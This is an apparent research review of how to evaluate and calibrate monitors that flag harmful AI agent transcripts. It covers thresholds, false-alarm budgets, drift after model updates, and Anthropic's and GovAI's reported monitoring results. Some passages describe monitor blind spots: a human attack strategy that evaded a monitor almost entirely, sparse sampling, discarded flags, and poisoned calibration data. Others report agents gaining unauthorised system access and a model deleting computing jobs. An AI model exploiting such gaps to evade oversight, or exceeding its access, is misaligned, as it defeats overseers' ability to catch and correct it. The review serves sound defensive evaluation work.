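Published precision can be much higher than precision in deployment because test sets contain a larger share of harmful transcripts. *StepShield* (2026) reports that about 60% of one monitor's alerts were correct, with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false alarms. But 8.1% of its test transcripts were harmful, a share the paper treats as realistic. If one in 10,000 transcripts were harmful, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that only 0.17% of alerts were correct.

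Like precision, F1, a common summary score, depends on the share of items that are harmful, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and detection. A monitor with 95% detection and 10% false alarms has an F1 of 0.93 when half the items are harmful and 0.002 when one in 10,000 is. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out for this reason, and a threshold that maximises it on a balanced benchmark will usually flag too many items in a real stream. F1 also doesn't account for the consequences of each type of error. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors that check the actions of authorised hacking agents, points out that a miss lets a forbidden action go ahead, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate one to a person. Too many false alarms can still lead that person to approve everything.

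### Ties at the top of the scale

Sometimes no threshold that flags anything can meet the false-alarm budget. One monitor tested by Pramod and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.907 but gave the highest possible score to 15% of benign transcripts. Any threshold that flagged anything therefore had a false-alarm rate of at least 15%, which exceeded their 10% budget. They chose 10% because it was the loosest common budget that most of their monitors could meet. At 2%, they tried three main monitors, all running on the model Gemma 4, on two kinds of attack, and five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

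*Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) flags everything above the threshold and a random share of the items tied at it, so that the monitor meets a budget of 1%, 2% or 5% exactly. The monitor with the 15% floor could meet a 10% budget by flagging two-thirds of its top-scoring transcripts at random. It would then miss about a third of the harmful transcripts with that score.

Finer scores are a better remedy if they reflect real differences between transcripts. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number score per message. A threshold of 9 produced about 14% false alarms and a threshold of 10 produced none, so the monitor had to use 10, and it caught 55% of the attacks in which users split up a harmful request. Most of the other models averaged five scores per message, which allows thresholds between 9 and 10. Averaging still can't separate transcripts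 that get a 10 every time.

### Seventeen monitors with a 10% budget

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. Fourteen of the configurations were prompts for a language model, and three were ready-made safety classifiers. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent on their own. In a prompt injection, a tool result such as an email contains a malicious instruction. The table shows four of the prompts on Gemma 4, at the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms within 10%.

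| What the monitor scores | Decomposition: AUROC | Detection | Flagged in time | Injection: AUROC | Detection | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | No threshold | No threshold |
| The agent's current action, in context | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
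| Quotes that another call extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that scored the whole conversation failed on injections because every transcript in that test contained the malicious instruction, including the benign ones, where the agent ignored it. The monitor gave the top score to 63% of benign transcripts. Asking the same model to score the agent's action rather than the whole conversation solved the problem.

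A transcript counts as "flagged in time" if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the attacker's goal. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for this measure separately, so it may differ from the one for detection. On decomposition attacks, even the best monitor flagged only half of the harmful transcripts in time, and nearly all its other flags came too early. A stricter threshold can improve timing while lowering detection, because it can remove early flags so that the first flag comes later.

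The researchers examined 21 of the early flags and judged that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, which their rules place before the start of harm. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. An operator who wants early warnings would value many of these flags, so the timing figures probably understate how useful the monitors are.

Another test shows that a monitor can compare pairs accurately and still flag too many harmless transcripts. The researchers copied 582 harmful transcripts up to the decisive step and had the agent refuse instead. The monitor that scored actions gave the harmful step a higher score than the refusal in 561 pairs and tied on the other 21, for a matched-pair accuracy of 98%. Yet it flagged 79% of the transcripts that ended in a refusal, because of earlier messages that both versions shared. Some of these flags were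 justified because the agent had taken harmful steps before it refused. But when the refusal came before any harmful step, monitors that scored actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models, well above the 10% budget they had met on ordinary benign traffic.

One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and the attackers didn't adapt to the monitors, so detection could be lower in practice.

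### How many benign cases a threshold needs

Pramod and colleagues set the thresholds in the table using the same benign transcripts they used to measure false alarms. They also tried setting thresholds in advance, using 58 benign transcripts for the decomposition attacks and aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. Thresholds set on small samples can miss the target in either direction. The monitor that scored actions had a false-alarm rate of 13.0%, and the share of attacks it flagged in time fell from 43% to 21%. On a different model, the monitor that scored extracted quotes had a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, and its detection rate fell from 86% to 54%.

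A certified threshold limits the risk of being too lenient. Suppose developers score n independent benign transcripts and flag only scores above the highest of them. Let q be the score that a share α of all benign transcripts exceed. The threshold is too lenient only if all n transcripts in the sample score below q, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. For 95% confidence this has to be 5% or less, so

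n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

If the threshold is set so that no benign transcript in a sample exceeds it, the sample size needed for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within its limit is roughly three divided by that limit. A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which one of the benign transcripts may exceed.

| False-alarm limit | Benign cases needed, none above the threshold | Benign cases needed, one above the threshold |
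|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Getting close to the limit without exceeding it requires an even larger sample. With 372 negative cases and a 5% limit, Gao could let 11 of them, or 3%, exceed the threshold. Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold keeps the guarantee valid when scores tie, but also flagging scores equal to it could break the guarantee.

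These numbers hold only for independent cases. A hundred transcripts of the same database migration may give little more information than one if they share a context offset. New cases also have to come from the same distribution. Gao's thresholds, certified for a 10% false alarm rate, gave nearly 20% when the tasks changed. The 95% is a probability over samples, so a company that certifies 20 thresholds on separate samples should expect one to be too lenient if each only just meets the requirement.

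Companies can often collect 2,995 benign transcripts more easily than they can find people to label them. They don't need labels if the budget limits the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags. If none of 299 randomly chosen recent transcripts exceeds the threshold, the same calculation shows that the monitor flags at most 1% of the stream. A harmful transcript in the sample can only raise the threshold, which protects the reviewers' time but may cause the monitor to catch fewer harmful transcripts.

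Certifying a monitor's detection rate is harder because it requires harmful cases. The monitor would have to catch 11 out of 11 independent harmful cases to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 75% of harm, and 59 out of 59 to show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%. Those cases would also have to resemble the attacks that eventually occur, which nobody can sample in advance.

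### False alarms over many steps

A monitor that checks an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each benign step has a false-alarm rate F and the steps are independent, the rate for a transcript of k steps is

1 − (1 − F)^k

| False-alarm rate per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Steps in one transcript are rarely independent. If the false alarm rate is 5% per step, the rate per ten-step transcript can range from 5%, when the same harmless feature sets off an alarm at every step, to 50%, when no transcript has more than one false alarm. As Gao points out, the rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per transcript, and testing more steps doesn't solve this.

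The remedy is to count whole transcripts rather than steps. *PrefixGuard* (2026) predicts when agents will fail at a task and raises an alert the first time the score passes the threshold. It defines its false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs with an alert. Developers can set such a threshold by using the highest score in each benign transcript as that transcript's score. The 299 cases needed for a 1% limit then have to be whole transcripts. They should also be about as long as those in deployment, because a longer transcript has more chances of reaching a high score.

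### Conformal risk control

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set one threshold for a whole sequence using conformal risk control, a method that limits the average error rate on new cases. A verifier model scores the output after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. To choose it, the method takes n safe sequences and counts how many would raise an alarm at any step. It then picks the most sensitive threshold at which

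(safe sequences with an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ false-alarm limit

With 99 safe sequences and a 5% limit, at most four may raise an alarm, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. The 1 added to the four alarms allows for an error on the next case, as in the SCOPE method for comparisons. Counting whole sequences avoids assuming that the steps within each one are independent.

This method needs fewer cases than a certified threshold. The minimum is 19 safe sequences for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. But its guarantee is weaker because, like SCOPE's, it holds only on average over possible samples, and developers draw only one. If scores are continuous and the threshold allows four alarms among 99 safe sequences, there is a 44% chance that the true rate of false alarms exceeds 5%. A certified threshold would allow only one alarm among the 99. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a high-probability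 version of their method, which is stricter in the same way.

The two single-threshold methods were tested on step-by-step mathematics, where an alarm should mean a wrong answer, and on two sets of harmful output. They were compared with e-valuators, which train a separate model for each step and test whether the sequence of scores looks more like a failure than a success. Both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within their guarantees, but one e-valuator exceeded its limit on mathematics answers from Mistral-7B at the 5% and 10% settings. The e-valuators caught more of the wrong answers, but later than the single thresholds, which flagged them about halfway through.

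Detection depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. It was close to 100% with a verifier trained to spot harmful text as it appears, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, replacing the mathematics verifier with the answering model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, cut detection from above 90% to about 50%.

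The mathematics tests used false-alarm limits between 5% and 50%, far looser than a company with millions of transcripts could accept. The method can limit missed harm instead of false alarms if it is calibrated on unsafe sequences. In the mathematics tests, this kept misses within the chosen limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

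## How should an evaluation test flagging?

An evaluation should have the monitor score each transcript alone, set a threshold using separate data, and then count the harmful and benign transcripts the monitor flags in new data. Researchers can start with an existing pairwise benchmark, but they have to add ordinary benign traffic. If people review the flags, the evaluation should also count how many harmful transcripts reach the reviewers. Developers have to repeat the test after every update, because an update can raise the false-alarm rate about fifteenfold while barely changing AUROC.

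### From pairs to flags

Researchers can convert a pairwise benchmark in five steps:

1. Split the benchmark into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all transcripts of the same task on the same side.
2. Have the monitor score each transcript alone, using the deployment prompt and giving no hint that a second version exists or that half the transcripts are harmful.
3. Calculate accuracy on matched pairs and on pooled pairs in the test set.
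4. Choose a threshold from the benign calibration transcripts, and don't change it afterwards.
5. Apply the threshold to the test set and report detection and false-alarm rates with intervals, overall and for each group of tasks. Count each transcript once, however many of its steps raise an alarm.

An exact binomial interval is suitable if the transcripts are independent. If several come from the same task, researchers can use a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks.

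Gao proposes writing down eight choices that define what a result applies to. They include what the monitor predicts, when it reads the score, what one alarm covers, and which simpler monitor serves as the baseline. The baseline should have all the information visible at the same moment. Otherwise, a monitor may look useful only because it read the transcript later.

### Forty invented pairs

Suppose the test set has 40 pairs, half from tasks that clean up files and half from tasks that handle credentials. The monitor gives scores from 1 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

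| Task | Number of pairs | Benign score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File clean-up | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| File clean-up | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Credentials | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Credentials | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Credentials | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The monitor orders 38 of the 40 matched pairs correctly, or 95%. Pooling gives 1,600 pairs, of which it gets 1,190 right (ties counting half), or 74%. The monitor gets all 400 pairs that compare a harmful file transcript with a benign credentials transcript wrong, and these account for nearly all its errors.

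The calibration set has 100 benign transcripts of each kind, and the target is a false-alarm rate of 5%. A threshold of 7 would flag 26 of the 200, which is too many. A threshold of 8 flags eight, or 4%, so the researchers fix it at 8. (A certified threshold would need a wider margin.) On the test set it gives these results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Test transcripts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
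|---|---|---|
| All | 45% (29–62%) | 5% (1–17%) |
| File clean-up | 0% (0–17%) | 0% (0–17%) |
| Credentials | 90% (68–99%) | 10% (1–32%) |

A monitor with 95% pairwise accuracy has missed every harmful file transcript because of a context offset. Separate thresholds for file and credential tasks would fix this here. Among the benign calibration transcripts for file tasks, 30 scored 3 and none scored higher, so the same rule gives a threshold of 4. For credential tasks, eight scored 8 or more, including one that scored 9, so the threshold is 9. With these thresholds, the monitor would catch 35 of the 40 harmful test transcripts and raise no false alarms on the 40 benign ones, although that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

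If every transcript had ten steps, and each of the two false alarms at the shared threshold of 8 came from a single step, the false-alarm rate per step would be only 0.5%, but reviewers would still have to open 5% of benign transcripts.

Other monitors will show different gaps between the numbers:

| Discrepancy | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge orders pairs well when it sees both items, but badly from standalone scores | Ties, or reliance on the contrast | Finer scores, or a clearer description of what is forbidden |
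| Matched accuracy is far above pooled accuracy | Context offsets | A threshold for each context |
| Pooled accuracy is high but detection is low | Benign items among the highest scores | A better monitor for the hardest benign cases |
| False alarms are much more common in the test set than in calibration | Different kinds of task, or too few calibration cases | More benign data from the stream itself |

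Results by group matter even when the overall rate is within its limit. Gao notes that an operator could instead require the worst group to stay within the limit, but the evaluation would then need enough cases in every group to check this. The twenty per group in the example would be too few.

### What rescoring cannot supply

In the example, where half the transcripts are harmful, precision is 90%. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, it would be 0.9%. Simple arithmetic can correct for this difference, provided the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same in the real stream.

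A benchmark's benign transcripts may not resemble those from ordinary use, because they come from tasks chosen for planting attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) addresses a similar problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The researchers set thresholds once on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset, and once on prompts from real users. Each time, they measured false alarms on separate prompts from the same source. A company can likewise set a threshold on some of its own recent transcripts and measure false alarms on others. This takes few labels if harm is rare.

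The harmful half is harder to replace, since a misaligned agent may choose an attack that the researchers didn't think of, or one that it expects the monitor to miss. The labels can also be misleading. *Beyond AUROC* checked two popular benchmarks by hand and found that their labels didn't reliably track actionable harm, so it describes its detection rate as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented. It reports this rate separately for each family of attacks, so readers can at least see which kinds the monitor misses.

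### Estimating how common harm is

A company may want to know how much harm its stream contains, as well as which transcripts to read. The share flagged is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. But if the company knows the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F, it can correct for both. Solving the earlier formula for the share flagged, pD + (1 − p)F, for the prevalence p gives

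p = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

If a monitor that detects 75% of bad transcripts and falsely flags 1% of good ones flags 1.5% of all transcripts, the estimated share that are bad is (1.5 − 1)/(75 − 1), or about 0.68%, less than half the share flagged.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and adds an interval that allows for uncertainty in the two error rates. In the paper's simulations, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, and the researchers estimated those rates from 200 labelled answers. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected share of answers marked correct almost never did.

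The correction doesn't require calibrated scores, because it uses only the average rates at which the monitor flags harmful and benign transcripts at one threshold, not the probability that a particular transcript is harmful. It still works when prevalence changes, as long as those two rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that several other correction methods become biased in that case.

Suppose the company in the example estimated F from 3,000 benign transcripts and D from 100 harmful ones, then ran the monitor on a million. The interval that Lee and colleagues propose for the estimate would run from about 0.15% to 1.1%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for about 97% of the variance, so labelling more harmful transcripts would barely narrow the interval. Labelling 3,100 random transcripts from the stream and ignoring the monitor would have been more precise, at roughly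 0.7% plus or minus 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues also found that using human labels directly gave lower variance for all seven judges they compared on Chatbot Arena. The monitor is more useful when a company wants a new estimate every week without new labels.

The correction is close to useless for very rare harm. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, this monitor flags 1.0074% of the stream, and a company that had measured F as 1.01% instead of 1% would get a negative prevalence estimate. A wrong detection rate also distorts the estimate. If real attacks are subtler than the test attacks and the monitor catches only 25% of them, the 1.5% flag rate implies a prevalence of about 2.1%, roughly three times the estimate of 0.68%.

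### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview gives detection results for the monitor that reads the prompts and outputs of the company's internal agents. Anthropic had replaced a version that gave its verdict immediately with one that reasons first.

| Test | Flagged by earlier version | Flagged by reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
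| Transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy devised by a person | About 0% | About 0% |
| All monitored internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and devised the attack strategy. The same monitor therefore has a detection rate of 100% or nearly zero depending on who wrote the attacks. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its model would find and use the worst weaknesses without being told about them, but measuring the detection rate can't test this judgment about the agent.

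The last row shows that the new monitor flags more than three times as much traffic as the old one, so some of its extra detections may come from a lower threshold for flagging rather than better judgment. Comparing both versions at the same flag rate would separate the two explanations.

Monitors also miss whatever they don't read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 2026 post on the blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic sampled 25% of impactful tool calls from its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If each call is sampled independently, then at the 25% rate a monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least part of a transcript with ten such calls, and at the 0.2% rate it has a 2% chance. According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

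Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that offline monitoring now covered most other internal uses of the company's most capable agents. It acknowledged that earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million past transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging, but a search with a detection rate of 40% could also find all four, and known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones.

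### How many attacks reach a person

GovAI argues that such figures don't let outsiders judge how well offline monitoring works. Its main criticism of Anthropic is that the company reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. The two rates can differ because later filters can discard flagged attacks. OpenAI's monitor matched every employee report, but GovAI points out that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

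The losses at each stage compound. If a company monitors half its transcripts, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads, filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they see, the company catches 32% of attacks. Publishing only the 90% flag rate would make the system look much more effective than it is.

GovAI recommends that companies:

- report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
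- report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- report the share of those that reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

The April update partly meets the second recommendation. Anthropic inserted the five red-teaming transcripts into a day of real traffic, and the later stages passed on four of them. With only five transcripts, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had no such test for its other main monitor, which reads only the agents' outputs, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many attacks the new ones would miss. The share passed on could also fall as traffic grows, because the filters discard 95% of flags and a researcher sees only about 30 summaries a week.

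The loss that worries GovAI has occurred in practice. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached reviewers. Anthropic thinks the second stage was probably screening for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss flagged cases. Anthropic found that staff who checked flagged training environments had dismissed some real problems as false positives, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissal. Although these staff were reviewing environments rather than agent transcripts, their mistakes show why GovAI asks for the escalation rate. Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. One of the four incidents in the large search dates from January 2026, but Anthropic first identified it in August.

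### When the model or the monitor changes

All these measurements describe one version of a system. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a company updates a model but not its monitor. They used activation monitors with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version and scored the same prompts again, using the same monitors and thresholds.

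In the first phase of the study, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second phase, it doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in another. The phases used different kinds of update and different input formats, so the study doesn't show whether either difference caused the contrast. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across all 18 tests, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and a check based on AUROC raised no warnings.

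Adding the same amount to every score pushes more benign prompts over the threshold without changing AUROC. If benign scores are normally distributed, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-alarm rate to 15%. A wider spread of scores can also raise the rate. Shire and Kim found that the new mean and standard deviation of benign scores predicted the change in false alarms within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests, but in only 77% of the 22 tests where the rate had changed.

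Developers can check a new model's false-alarm rate with little effort and no new labels. They keep the benign prompts used to set the threshold, run them through the new model, and estimate the rate from the new scores. Across a larger set of tests, the new check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while the AUROC check caught 2%. The new check also correctly passed 90% of the other cases. Choosing a new threshold from the stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

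Companies that use several thresholds can recalibrate the whole scale at once. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that converts each release's scores to a scale defined by false-alarm rates. With 100,000 benign scores, the 100th highest marks a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and the method maps that score to 0.5. On the new scale, 0.3 always corresponds to a rate of 1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. A team that blocks at 0.5 and sends alerts at 0.3 can then keep both thresholds when a new release arrives.

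Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the scale and 139,315 others to check it. The false-alarm rate was 1.02% for a target of 1%, and 0.1005% for a target of 0.1%. This is evidence that the scale holds for new transactions, but the test used a single version of one detector, so it doesn't show whether the scale holds after a real update. Low rates also take a lot of data to measure precisely, since estimating a 0.1% rate to within a quarter of its value requires about 64,000 benign cases.

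Both methods assume that the benign examples still resemble the stream. Stored prompts can reveal a change in the model, but only recent traffic can show a change in what agents are asked to do. However, recent traffic may contain attacks, and stored data can be tampered with. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% target lets ten of the 1,000 prompts exceed the threshold, and all ten were the harmful ones.

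Recalibration on benign data also can't show whether detection has fallen. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the monitor to miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack reduced detection in three of five runs, and neither the AUROC check nor the false-alarm rate estimate revealed the drop. Testing on a stored set of labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed it each time.
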